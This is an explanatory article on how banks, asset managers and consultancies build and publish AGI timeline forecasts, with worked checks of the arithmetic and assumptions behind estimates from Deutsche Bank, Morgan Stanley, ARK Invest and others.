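# AGI timelines in bank and consultancy research: how the forecasts are built and how reliable they have been

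## What bank and consultancy forecasts of AGI are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. For years, forecasts of when it would arrive came from AI researchers, heads of AI labs and forecasting enthusiasts. Banks, investment firms and consultancies now publish forecasts too, because the timing affects their clients' investments in chip makers, power companies, software firms and government bonds. Some of these forecasts name a year, while others project economic changes that could only happen if AI reached a certain level by a certain time.

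Few banks publish an AGI date with a probability. Most publish figures for spending, revenue or growth and leave readers to infer the timing they assume. On his personal blog, Dubach reviewed twelve AI reports from ten large banks (he counts nine but names ten) in *Every Bulge Bracket Bank Agrees on AI*. He quotes their figures for data-centre spending, economic output and electricity demand, but no AGI date. UBS comes closest to giving one, mentioning an AGI trajectory before moving straight on to what investors should do.

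### Who writes the research and who pays for it

Sell-side analysts work at banks and brokers and write for investor clients whose trading or other business their employer wants. According to the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, brokers traditionally bundled the cost of research with trading commissions, until the European rules known as MiFID II made them charge for the two separately. Many British fund managers then absorbed the cost and research spending fell sharply, according to Skadden's *FCA Finalises Rules Providing Fund Managers a Joint Payment Option* (2025). Kent (2023), in *UK Investment Research Review*, recommended letting managers choose between separate and joint payment, and the regulator has since allowed joint payment again. Bundling remains common in the United States, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. A bank's note on AGI may therefore have no price of its own.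 The bank benefits if the note leads clients to trade, take a meeting or remember the bank when they have a deal to do, and a striking note is probably more likely to have that effect.

The bank may also do business with the companies its note describes. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, analysts who recommend a specific security must disclose whether their firm has a position in it, makes a market in it or has an investment banking relationship with the company. An essay on when AGI will arrive may not recommend any security, so the rule may tell its readers little about the bank's interests. Dubach identifies some of them. Goldman Sachs earns advisory fees on the data-centre and energy deals it writes about, Barclays lends to energy infrastructure, and Citi expects AI to speed the spread of electronic trading, from which it earns revenue. He argues that agreement among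 the banks is weaker evidence than the same agreement among analysts with nothing to sell, though he doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty. This is consistent with *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008), which found that stock recommendations become more optimistic as conflicts of interest grow.

Large banks also run thematic research units, which study long-term subjects such as ageing, energy or AI rather than particular shares. At one of these, the Deutsche Bank Research Institute, the strategist Adrian Cox writes reports on AI and presents them to the bank's wealthy clients. His slides combine productivity statistics with internet memes (Cox, 2025). The Goldman Sachs Global Institute publishes essays by people from elsewhere in the bank, including Dimitris Tsementzis, who leads an applied AI team in its engineering division. These units bring in little money directly, and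 banks fund them as a service to clients and as publicity. Bank economists are funded in much the same way. They forecast growth, inflation and interest rates, and usually treat AI as an assumption about productivity.

Asset managers earn fees, normally a percentage of the money they manage. Their "buy-side" analysts advise them on what to buy and stand to gain when the advice is right, according to the SEC's *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*. But asset managers publish material for outsiders to attract and keep customers. DWS's *AI in 2026* (2026), for example, concludes that the AI boom strengthens the case for selective stock picking, which is the service active fund managers charge for.

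Consultancies such as McKinsey and Bain earn their money from projects for companies and governments, and give away much of their research as advertising. The technology advisory firms Gartner and Forrester sell research subscriptions, advice and conference places to companies that buy or make technology. Their typical reader is planning a budget rather than choosing shares. Forrester's *Are We Ready To Talk AGI Yet?*, a blog post announcing the firm's AGI research, calls AGI inevitable, gives no date, and invites readers to a keynote on the subject at the firm's summit.

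### What outsiders can read

The full notes go to clients, while the public gets essays, outlooks for private investors and summaries, such as an article on a Deutsche Bank website about a note by Cox on AI research tools. Even the free material comes with warnings. Deutsche Bank's 2026 outlook for wealth clients counts as marketing material in Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific, but not in the United States. In the outlook, the bank cautions that its forecasts rest on assumptions, opinions and hypothetical models that may prove wrong.

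Outsiders learn about the other reports from journalists who have obtained a copy, and sometimes from journalists relying on other outlets' coverage. Futurism cites a Goldman Sachs client note that it learned of from Fortune, which had seen the note. Longport's site covers a report by George Saravelos, Deutsche Bank's head of foreign exchange research, through another outlet's summary. Second-hand coverage tends to keep a forecast's year and dollar figure, but an editor can easily cut the definition, probability and conditions because they take up more space.

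### AGI, superintelligence and transformative AI

The date in a forecast often depends more on how AGI is defined than on the arithmetic. According to Portfolio's *Falba ütközhet a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), Deutsche Bank defines AGI as AI that equals or exceeds human ability at a given cognitive task. If that wording is taken literally, chess programs already qualified in the 1990s. The bank must mean something more demanding, since it also estimates that the hardware for training an AGI would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

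*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND Europe, defines AGI as AI that matches people at most economically useful cognitive work, and gives a window of 2030 to 2040 for its arrival. A public essay by the Canadian bank RBC uses a stricter definition, AGI "capable of replicating every human task", and poses its arrival within a decade as a "what if". RBC's definition includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing, so a system could meet the RAND Europe definition but not RBC's if robots lagged behind software.

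Forrester defines AGI without comparing it to people, as "software that can autonomously act in pursuit of goals across domains", learning skills and building software tools as it goes. It divides AGI into stages. "Competent" AGI carries out multiday tasks within one domain under supervision. "Independent" AGI works across related domains with minimal oversight. "Strategic" AGI runs long initiatives across several domains and may found businesses. A forecaster who counts the competent stage as AGI will give a much earlier year than one who waits for the strategic stage, even though both are using Forrester's definition. Forrester reasonably presents the stages as something executives can observe and track, but the only quantity it attaches to them is "multiday".

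Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts in all or nearly all intellectual fields. Forrester puts it at the top of its scale and advises clients to ignore it as "pure speculation". In *Will AI lead to superintelligence or just super-automation?*, Tsementzis of Goldman Sachs describes it as an intellect far superior to our own and suggests that existing models may be heading for "super-automation" instead. The usual argument for expecting superintelligence soon after AGI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. Since September 2026 the word has also had a political sense, because President Trump ordered the federal government to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to World Journal's *德銀：超級智慧難實現 但AI仍能提升生產力*. An American official's figure for "superintelligence" may therefore concern ordinary AI.

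Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, however it works. The term suits economists because they can look for changes in output and wages without having to define intelligence. Under this definition, the arrival date also depends on how fast firms adopt the technology. An AGI that few companies could afford, or that regulators kept out of hospitals and courts, would not be transformative for years, though a collection of narrower systems might be. RBC uses the term "Transformational AI" without defining it, which would make a forecast in those terms very hard to judge right or wrong.

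### Median, base case, scenario and opinion

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, and the best ones assign probabilities to different years. The median date is the year by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level. The base case is the outcome that an analyst considers most likely and builds estimates on. People often use "median date" and "base case" interchangeably, but the two can be years apart.

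Suppose an analyst gives AGI a 40 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2032, a 35 per cent chance of arriving between 2033 and 2050, and a 25 per cent chance of coming later or never. Her base case is "by 2032" because that is the most likely of the three outcomes. If she spreads the 35 per cent evenly over its eighteen years, her median falls early in 2038. She has no average date, because she gives some probability to AGI never arriving. A reader who sees only the words "base case" would be unlikely to guess that it has a 60 per cent chance of being wrong. The base case could also change if she divided up the years differently.

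Base cases usually depend on further assumptions. For its view of AI shares, DWS assumes, among other things, that the United States avoids recession for three years and that the Federal Reserve does not have to raise interest rates significantly. If either assumption is wrong, the view can be wrong too, even if the technology performs as DWS expects.

A scenario describes a possible future, and it becomes a forecast only when somebody attaches a probability. Saravelos describes two scenarios, and an investor can prepare for both without believing in either. In one, AI replaces human workers completely, wealth concentrates, and the economy drifts towards deflation and low interest rates. In the other, AI only assists people, demand recovers, and inflation and interest rates rise moderately.

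Headlines tend to present scenarios as predictions. Anthropic, an AI developer, titled a policy paper *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*, which Financial Express covered under the headline *Anthropic says AGI could arrive by 2028*. The scenarios the newspaper describes are set in 2028 and differ over export controls on chips and the size of America's lead over China. News outlets also described Deutsche Bank's October 2026 report in conflicting ways. Interfax's *В Deutsche Bank считают, что лучшие ИИ-модели к 2030 году будут "суперинтеллектом"* opened with superintelligence by 2030 as a prediction, Minfin's *ШІ, який сам ставить завдання* (2026) called it a scenario, and World Journal reported that the bank's basic view was that superintelligence will not be reached.

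Quoted opinions are looser than any of these. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke in December 2025 of AGI in five to ten years, in May 2026 of about 2030, and later of 2028 or 2029. He also acknowledged that he had meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject seriously. Analysts give such opinions too. Jim Reid, who heads thematic research at Deutsche Bank, told Bloomberg Television that companies would need "a number of years" to embed AI properly. Fortune (2026) presented this as a warning about overambitious timelines, but Reid was talking about economic benefits, and his remark is compatible with almost any date for AGI.

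### The parts of a calculated date

Some forecasters calculate a date instead of borrowing or asserting one. Every such calculation needs a threshold (the level that counts as arrival), a starting point (the level today), a growth rate, and some account of what might slow the growth. If the quantity doubles at a steady pace, the waiting time is

years = log₂(threshold ÷ starting point) × doubling time in years.

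The formula can be applied to a growth rate from UBS, which notes, as Dubach reports, that the length of task an AI can complete has doubled every seven months. If, purely for illustration, the starting point is a task that takes a person one hour, reaching a working month of 160 hours requires about 7.3 doublings, or a little over four years. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours requires about eleven doublings, or nearly six and a half years, so a threshold more than twelve times as high adds only about two years. The growth rate matters more, since a doubling time of four months would bring the working year less than four years away. The forecaster must still argue separately that a machine able to do a year-long task is an AGI, because the formula does not establish this.

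Constraints can outweigh all of this. If the doubling time stays at seven months for five doublings and a shortage of electricity then stretches it to fourteen, AI will reach tasks that take a person a working year in almost ten years instead of six and a half. Barclays, in Dubach's summary, expects American data centres to use 560 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, against 150 to 175 now. Goldman Sachs estimates that 60 per cent of the new supply they need will require new generating capacity. Shortages of money, chips, permits or training data can also slow progress. A forecaster who only extends a trend line assumes that none of these constraints will slow it.

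### Compute, capital expenditure and run rate

Many calculated dates start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. This total is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that capacity the training run actually uses, and the length of the run in seconds. A hundred thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40 per cent of capacity for ninety days, perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

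Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Accountants spread the cost over the life of the asset, so $100 billion of equipment with a five-year life reduces profits by $20 billion a year, but growth statistics include investment as it happens. According to Dubach, Bank of America found that AI capex added 1.4 to 1.5 percentage points to American growth in the first half of 2025, when the economy was growing at about 2 per cent. That contribution would have been the same if the finished data centres had proved useless. Capex also does not translate directly into training compute, because much of the equipment serves existing customers.

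A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year, usually the latest month times twelve. For a fast-growing company, it is well above actual sales for the year. If revenue grows by 10 per cent a month and reaches $2 billion in December, the run rate is $24 billion, while revenue for the year is about $15 billion. The same method applies to spending. Goldman Sachs puts capex by the largest cloud companies at $800 million a day, which is about $290 billion a year if the pace holds.

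### Figures that imply a date

Spending and revenue totals are the most common bank figures and the hardest to turn into a timeline, because a company might build on the same scale whether it expects AGI in 2029 or expects a billion people to keep using chatbots. Deutsche Bank expects the big cloud companies to invest more than $5 trillion over five years, according to El Colombiano's *Banco alemán cuestiona impacto económico de la IA*. UBS sees a revenue opportunity of $2.6 trillion by 2030.

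Growth forecasts can imply a view on when AGI will arrive without naming a year. Santander's report, which Dubach finds the most rigorous of the twelve, quotes estimates of how much AI will raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over ten years. They range from 0.7 per cent, estimated by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to between 10 and 15 per cent. Even 15 per cent over ten years is about 1.4 per cent a year. That would be a very good decade, but it is far less growth than people usually expect if they think AI will do most cognitive work. An economist who uses it as a base case is implicitly assuming that AGI will not arrive within the decade, or that it will arrive but spread slowly.

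## Dates taken from laboratory chiefs, surveys and forecasting platforms

The quickest and probably most common way for an analyst to estimate when AGI will arrive is to adopt a forecast from the head of an AI laboratory, a survey of researchers or a website where volunteers make forecasts. This is reasonable, since few bank strategists are experts in machine learning. But the analyst also adopts the original forecaster's definition of AGI, conditions and biases, often without telling the client what they are.

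### The San Francisco Consensus

Deutsche Bank's October 2026 report, by Cox and Azeem Azhar, founder of the research group Exponential View, takes its starting date from the "San Francisco Consensus", according to Wallstreetcn's *生存还是毁灭？* (2026). Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, gave this name to the prevailing view in Silicon Valley that larger models and self-improving AI will produce superintelligence around 2030. The bank does not expect this because of fundamental limits on the speed that AI systems can reach, according to a MarketWatch story relayed by United Daily News. It also doubts that AI is close to improving itself, since companies keep hiring programmers rapidly while claiming that AI agents write most of their code, Interfax reports.

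Cox nevertheless considers what the consensus would mean for investors if it were right. AI of a given quality has become about thirteen times cheaper each year. Once it costs little more than the computing power it runs on, firms that use it could overwhelm firms that don't in every industry. Holding many different shares would then protect investors less, because the same change would affect all of them. A steady share price would not show that a company was safe, either. Shares in Chegg, an American education company, lost half their value in a day in May 2023 after its managers linked slower growth in new customers to ChatGPT, according to Minfin.

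None of this advice depends on the 2030 date because, as Wallstreetcn notes, it applies whether or not superintelligence arrives. The bank's five warning signs are more useful for timing. The first two are how much AI speeds up AI research and whether AI can complete whole jobs. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, the best agent can automate only 20 per cent of the work. The other three signs are the rental price of AI chips (up by about a third in a year), a widening gap between firms in revenue per employee, and weak hiring of junior staff that spreads to senior posts.

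In *The San Francisco Consensus*, Schmidt writes that most of the people leading AI development believe that bigger models will keep bringing rapid progress, that superintelligence is two to five years away, and that AI able to outperform people at many tasks will bring unprecedented benefits. He adds that a widely held belief can be wrong, and recalls that many people in Silicon Valley were too optimistic about the social effects of the internet in the 2000s. He also acknowledges that some leading thinkers doubt that large language models can lead to AGI.

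At a March 2026 conference, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, Schmidt described how ordinary AI progress is supposed to lead to superintelligence. In his example, a company with a thousand AI researchers switches on software that does the same job. It can run perhaps a million copies, because they need only electricity, and together they improve the next system faster than people could. He said people in San Francisco expected this within two to three years, but he also said the science for it did not exist yet. His evidence for a consensus was that everyone he knew there believed it, whereas a survey would record how many people answered and what they were asked.

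Schmidt has given different dates on different occasions, and not always for the same event. In the transcript *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, the San Francisco Consensus is that AGI as clever as the best mathematician, artist or politician will arrive within three to five years. In December 2025 he expected AI to be able to learn by itself within four years, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (2025). Three months later he gave two to three years for superintelligence. According to RAISE Summit's *Eric Schmidt*, a conference organiser's page about one of his speeches, many builders of AI think the world could be transformed in about three years, while his own estimate is about six. A bank that adopts the consensus is therefore quoting Schmidt on what other people believe, though he has himself allowed twice as long.

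### What executives leave out

Some reports quote laboratory chiefs directly. Morgan Stanley's March 2026 note, for example, quotes Elon Musk and Jimmy Ba, co-founders of the AI company xAI. But an executive's remark rarely includes everything a forecast needs. Hassabis's estimate of about 2030 came with a margin of "plus or minus a year", according to *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, an issue of the newsletter Faster, Please!. In January 2026 he had said that AGI might first need one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as memory and continual learning (the ability to keep learning after training). Nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, so a one-year margin is hard to justify. Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind with Hassabis, and thirteen co-authors were more cautious in *From AGI to ASI*, the paper the newsletter reviews. They accept that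 human-level AGI may take longer than a few years, and call predictions of when progress will level off difficult and uncertain.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and others who work at computers within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. *AI’s superintelligence gamble*, from the same newsletter, points out that he did not say whether AI would be able to do these tasks by then or whether businesses would already be using it for them. An analyst forecasting wages or demand for offices needs to know which he meant.

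### ARK Invest's adjusted Metaculus forecast

ARK Invest, an American asset manager known for its funds of fast-growing technology companies, takes a date for AGI from Metaculus and then corrects it. Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast events. They give probabilities for a range of dates, and the site combines their answers into a community median. The question ARK uses requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person) and do well on questions of knowledge and logic. The system must also assemble a complex model car from instructions, so the date depends partly on robotics.

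ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024) charts the expected wait for such a system on a logarithmic scale, using Metaculus data as of 3 January 2024. Before OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3, the average wait was 80 years. The later figures are 50, 34, 18 and 8 years, shown alongside labels for the launches of GPT-3, Google's LaMDA 2, ChatGPT and GPT-4. ARK then adds two projections, one assuming the forecast is "well-tuned" and one assuming the forecast error continues. ARK derived some of its estimates from forecasts for a weaker benchmark, so the chart may not follow a single question.

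If the forecast is well-tuned, each year that passes shortens the wait by one year and the expected date stays where it is, at about the start of 2032. If the error continues, the forecasters keep finding that they were too slow, and the date keeps moving closer. A reader can estimate how fast by dating the 50 years from GPT-3's announcement in mid-2020 and the 8 years from January 2024, about 3.6 years later. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the wait shrinks by the same percentage each year:

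annual factor = (8 ÷ 50)^(1 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 0.60

wait after t years = 8 × 0.60^t

Forecasters' expected wait for AGI shrinks by about 40 per cent a year and falls to one year in early 2028, when they would expect AGI in early 2029. A wait that shrinks by a fixed percentage never reaches zero, so the analyst has to decide where to stop the extrapolation.

The result depends heavily on how the analyst draws the trend line. On a linear scale, the wait fell by 42 years in 3.6 years, or nearly twelve years per year. At that pace, the remaining eight-year wait would have reached zero in September 2024. If the analyst uses percentages again but starts from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, when the wait was 18 years, it falls to one year in autumn 2026.

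The idea behind the correction is sensible. Forecasters who have brought their date forward several times and expect to do so again next year should do it now, because a predictable revision means they are ignoring something they already know. But several revisions in the same direction can also come from a run of surprises, and the launches on ARK's chart may have been surprises. Forecasters also sometimes overestimate progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed forecasts for 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The best score was 72 per cent when people made their forecasts, and some predicted about 90 per cent by the end of the year, but scores reached only about 80.

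The Metaculus median has not kept falling as ARK's extrapolation required. By the formula above, forecasters in mid-2026 should have expected AGI in a little over two years, in the autumn of 2028. According to *AGI Timelines*, an unsigned newsletter, the median was 2032 to 2033 for most of 2025 and 2031 in February 2026. Metaculus showed November 2030 at one point, but its list of questions in July 2026 gave October 2032, slightly later than the date in ARK's well-tuned case. ARK could still be right that AGI will come sooner than forecasters think, but for more than two years forecasters have not made the large revisions that ARK extrapolated.

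### Forrester's stages

Forrester gives no dates for its competent, independent and strategic stages of AGI, so no delay can disprove its claim that AGI is inevitable. It calls AGI "a trend, not a destination" and tracks progress by what software can do, as well as by how long and how independently it can work. A competent system also critiques and refines its own work, an independent one can negotiate priorities and build systems for a whole department, and a strategic one develops new knowledge.

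The stages could still help someone who uses an executive's date to see how much that executive expects AI to do. Schmidt's AGI, as clever as the best physicist, would have to reach at least the strategic stage. Suleyman's prediction about office work might need only competent systems, one for each profession, so his date of 2027 and Schmidt's estimate of three to five years could both be right.

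### Ten reports and three executives

Suppose ten banks publish reports that put AGI around 2030, and all ten rely on the same three executives. If the banks have done no work of their own on the date, a client who reads all ten reports has only three opinions, and the agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it may appear.

Statisticians can put a number on this. If n forecasts are equally accurate and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging

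n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasts. Ten forecasts with no correlation count as ten. With a correlation of 0.8, chosen here only as an illustration, they count as about 1.2. If each forecast has a typical error of five years, averaging ten independent ones reduces it to about 1.6 years, while averaging the ten correlated ones only reduces it to about 4.5.

The executives' opinions are not independent of one another either, because the executives follow the same research and compete for the same staff, and many have worked together. In March 2026 an interviewer told Schmidt, with some exaggeration, that everyone working in the field in San Francisco had once been one of his people at Google. The banks share a way of thinking as well as sources. Dubach found that all the banks he reviewed treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and draw similar historical analogies.

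A chatbot's forecast is unlikely to be an independent opinion. In a piece titled *2027*, the blogger therandomarchivist asked OpenAI's Astra to calculate when AI might begin building smarter versions of itself, then asked Anthropic's Claude to check the answer. Both models have probably learned from text full of the same executives' predictions.

A client can gauge how much evidence there is by tracing each date to its original source and counting the distinct sources. Close agreement between dates is a reason to check for copying, because people independently forecasting something this uncertain would probably differ by many years.

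### Financial interests and inside knowledge

Executives who are raising money have a reason to give early dates, because investors are more likely to pay for a data centre if they think AGI will arrive before its chips are obsolete. Schmidt said in March 2026 that he had started a data-centre company, and that America would be 92 gigawatts short of power by 2030. He estimated that 100 gigawatts of data centres would cost about $5 trillion and thought the country could raise it. He also thanked financiers "for funding our dreams, whether they work or not", according to The Singju Post. A bank that quotes his forecast should mention his investment, although he was open about it and it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

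Such forecasts can also be circular. In Noema's *Mapping AI’s Rapid Advance*, Schmidt expected AI agents to be communicating in ways people cannot understand "within five years, not 10", because so much money was going into the effort. If investors are spending that money because they expect AI to advance that quickly, their spending is not separate evidence that it will.

Defenders of these forecasts argue that laboratory chiefs know things outsiders don't. They see models before release, know how much computing power the next ones will get, and can watch AI at work in their own research teams. Some of this information becomes public. Schmidt repeated claims by research groups at OpenAI and Anthropic that computers were generating 10 to 20 per cent of the code in their research programmes. According to therandomarchivist, Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said on an earnings call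 in October 2026 that AI was already speeding up the training and release of Google's models, and that he expected this to accelerate further over the next twelve months. Executives can face legal trouble for misleading shareholders, so remarks on an earnings call probably deserve more weight than remarks at a conference.

This is a good reply for short-range forecasts. Someone who has tested an unreleased model should know more than an outsider about what AI will do over the following year, and Suleyman's deadline of 12 to 18 months is not much longer than that. A forecast for 2030 depends on models that nobody has started training and, if Hassabis is right, on discoveries that nobody has made. Laboratory chiefs have a much smaller advantage at that range, and their companies still need to raise the money.

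## Dates calculated from computing power

Forecasters who calculate a date for AGI usually start from computing power. Outsiders can estimate a laboratory's computing power from its chips and electricity supply, and the total has grown fairly steadily for years. In 2026 Morgan Stanley used computing power to forecast a leap in AI within months, and Deutsche Bank used it to work out what hardware an AGI would need. Both banks had to assume a link between computing power and AI's abilities, and the evidence for that link is much weaker than the evidence about the hardware.

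### Morgan Stanley's forecast for early 2026

In March 2026 Morgan Stanley told clients that a transformative leap in AI would come in the first half of the year, according to *Morgan Stanley warns an AI breakthrough Is coming in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The bank based this forecast on the unprecedented amount of compute that America's leading laboratories had accumulated. It cited Elon Musk's belief that training a model with ten times the compute doubles its "intelligence", and said the scaling laws behind this claim still held. Laboratory executives were also telling investors to expect progress that would "shock" them.

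Stephen Byrd, Morgan Stanley's head of thematic research, made the same case on the bank's podcast, *Thoughts on the Market*. He said that some labs now had ten times as much compute for training, and that if the scaling laws held, this would bring "about a doubling of the model capabilities".

Part of this argument is sensible. Compute tends to arrive in steps, because a laboratory that opens a large data centre can immediately start a much bigger training run. The model comes out some months later, after training and testing. An analyst who follows data centre construction may therefore know roughly when bigger models are due, but she still needs a way to estimate how much better they will be.

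### What ten times the compute does

A scaling law describes how a model's errors fall as it gets more compute, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training). Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers measure the prediction error as "loss", which is higher when the model gave the correct token a low probability. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of compute:

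loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by the same proportion. With an exponent of −0.05, that proportion is 11 per cent, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute.

This makes progress look slower than it is, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can bring the loss down to zero. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted a curve that levels off above zero. On their figures, ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of the avoidable error (the loss above that level), and halving the avoidable error takes about ninety times the compute. That is much more improvement for the same compute, but it is still well short of Musk's rule, even if "doubling intelligence" means halving avoidable error.

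Musk's rule does not define intelligence, and a suitable measure is hard to find. Morgan Stanley pointed to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that scored 83 per cent on GDPVal, a test in which graders compare a model's work with that of professionals. That score cannot double because the maximum is 100 per cent. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number, has no upper limit, but its zero point is arbitrary. A model that scores 150 on the index is therefore not twice as capable as one that scores 75, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

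Task length is measured in minutes and hours, so it is clear what doubling it means. The research organisation METR measures software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to 新浪网's *德銀：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026), this length rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 16 hours for the leading models, a 240-fold increase, or nearly eight doublings. Under Musk's rule, eight doublings would have required a hundred million times the compute.

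The actual increase in compute was far smaller. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, or 125-fold over three years. At that rate, Musk's rule would have predicted a little over two doublings in task length, from 4 minutes to about 17. The rule therefore greatly underestimates the growth in task length but overestimates the fall in prediction error, and an analyst who does not have to name the measure can defend the rule with either.

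The rule also gives no reason to expect a leap. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows tenfold every 17 months, so "intelligence" routinely doubles in that time. A leap would need compute to grow faster than usual, so Byrd's tenfold increase only qualifies if it took much less than 17 months. In late April, Tom Wigg, the bank's head of specialty sales in the Americas, said on the Morgan Stanley podcast that the market had been thinking about AI in linear terms and should think in exponential ones, and that "things are about to get weird". But steady exponential growth doesn't single out any particular half-year for a breakthrough.

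### Whether the leap came

Laboratories did release better models by the end of June 2026. GPT-5.4 was already available when Morgan Stanley made its forecast. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March. In June, Anthropic published its report on the safety and abilities of two more models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

METR's figures could support the forecast. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, managed tasks of about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview managed at least 16. But METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its tasks do not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The true increase could have been a third, which would be ordinary progress over a month or two, or much larger.

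The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no sign of a transformative leap in early 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year in data ending in December 2025, and by 14 points a year in data ending at the start of September 2026. The two estimates start from different months in 2024, so the one-point difference means little, but the later estimate should have been higher if the models of early 2026 had been far above the trend.

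The forecast could hardly have failed. According to Lichtenberg, Morgan Stanley named no test or score that would count as a leap, so almost any impressive release by the end of June would have counted. Only a spring without notable new models would have clearly proved the forecast wrong, which was very unlikely given how often laboratories release them. A forecast that the Epoch index would rise by 14 points in six months, twice its usual pace, would have told clients much more, but it would also have been easier to prove wrong.

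### Deutsche Bank's training run

Deutsche Bank's *AI boom or doom* (Cox and Azhar, October 2026) is much more specific. It assumes that training an AGI takes 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The bank calculates that 7.8 million of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips could complete the training in four months. They would draw 26 gigawatts (GW) of power, and the hardware would cost about $900 billion, according to Sina.

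Readers can check this from the figures themselves. Four months is about 10.5 million seconds, so each chip must perform

10³⁰ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶ × 1.05 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁶

operations a second, or 12 petaFLOP. According to 許, in *建1GW AI資料中心要470億美元！伯恩斯坦揭露輝達Vera Rubin天價建置成本*, the broker Bernstein puts the peak speed of a rack of 72 chips at 2,520 petaFLOP a second, or 35 per chip. The bank's chips would therefore run at about 35 per cent of their peak, which is realistic for a large training run.

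This may not hold if Bernstein's figure applies to 4-bit arithmetic rather than the more precise 8-bit kind. Chips work about twice as fast with 4-bit numbers, so a laboratory training in 8-bit would have to keep its chips at about 70 per cent of their peak speed for four months. Few if any large runs manage that, so the laboratory would need more chips, more time or 4-bit arithmetic.

The power and cost estimates also hold up. The chips would fill about 108,000 racks, which would draw 24 GW at Bernstein's figure of 220 kilowatts a rack. With cooling and other equipment, the total would be about 30 GW, based on Bernstein's estimate that a one-gigawatt site holds 3,557 racks. Deutsche Bank's estimate of 26 GW is between the two. The hardware would cost about $990 billion at Bernstein's price of $9.1 million a rack, or about $870 billion at the more widely quoted price of $8 million. Land,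 buildings and substations, which Bernstein puts at $15 billion per gigawatt, would add nearly $400 billion for a 26 GW site.

Interfax reports two further estimates that look inconsistent with these. One is that America's existing AI infrastructure could train an AGI in about four years. The four years are how long the computers would have to run, but readers could easily mistake the figure for a forecast that AGI is four years away. Four years is twelve times as long as four months, so the bank is treating all of America's present AI hardware as equal to about 650,000 Vera Rubin chips.

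The other, lower estimate is that training an AGI might need only about 6 GW and $300–500 billion of computing infrastructure. At the bank's power use per chip, 6 GW would run 1.8 million Vera Rubins, which would take about 17 months to perform 10³⁰ operations. The lower estimate could therefore be for a slower run, or for one on more efficient chips that don't exist yet. It isn't clear from Interfax's account which is the case, so the estimate with a stated chip count and duration is the better one to use.

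### The price of the cluster and the price of one run

The $900 billion would buy a cluster of computers, which the training run would occupy for four months. If the hardware lasts five years, four months of use accounts for one-fifteenth of its cost, or $60 billion. Electricity at Bernstein's price of 15 cents a kilowatt-hour would add about $11 billion, bringing the cost of the run to about $70 billion before salaries and failed attempts.

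Rental prices give a similar answer. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview with Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the interviewer puts the price of renting a gigawatt of AI compute at $10–13 billion a year. At that price, 26 GW for four months would cost between $87 billion and $113 billion. Rent should be higher than the owner's costs because it includes the owner's profit and the cost of the building.

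Deutsche Bank makes the same distinction in its figures for later years. It expects the computing and power equipment for an AGI cluster to fall to about $200 billion, with a single run costing about $20 billion. Press summaries can blur the two. Interfax lists the $900 billion as "expenses" straight after the four months and the 26 GW, so a reader could take it for the price of one run. A reader who then compared it with the $20 billion would think the cost of training an AGI was about to fall by 98 per cent, when the bank actually expects the hardware to become 78 per cent cheaper.

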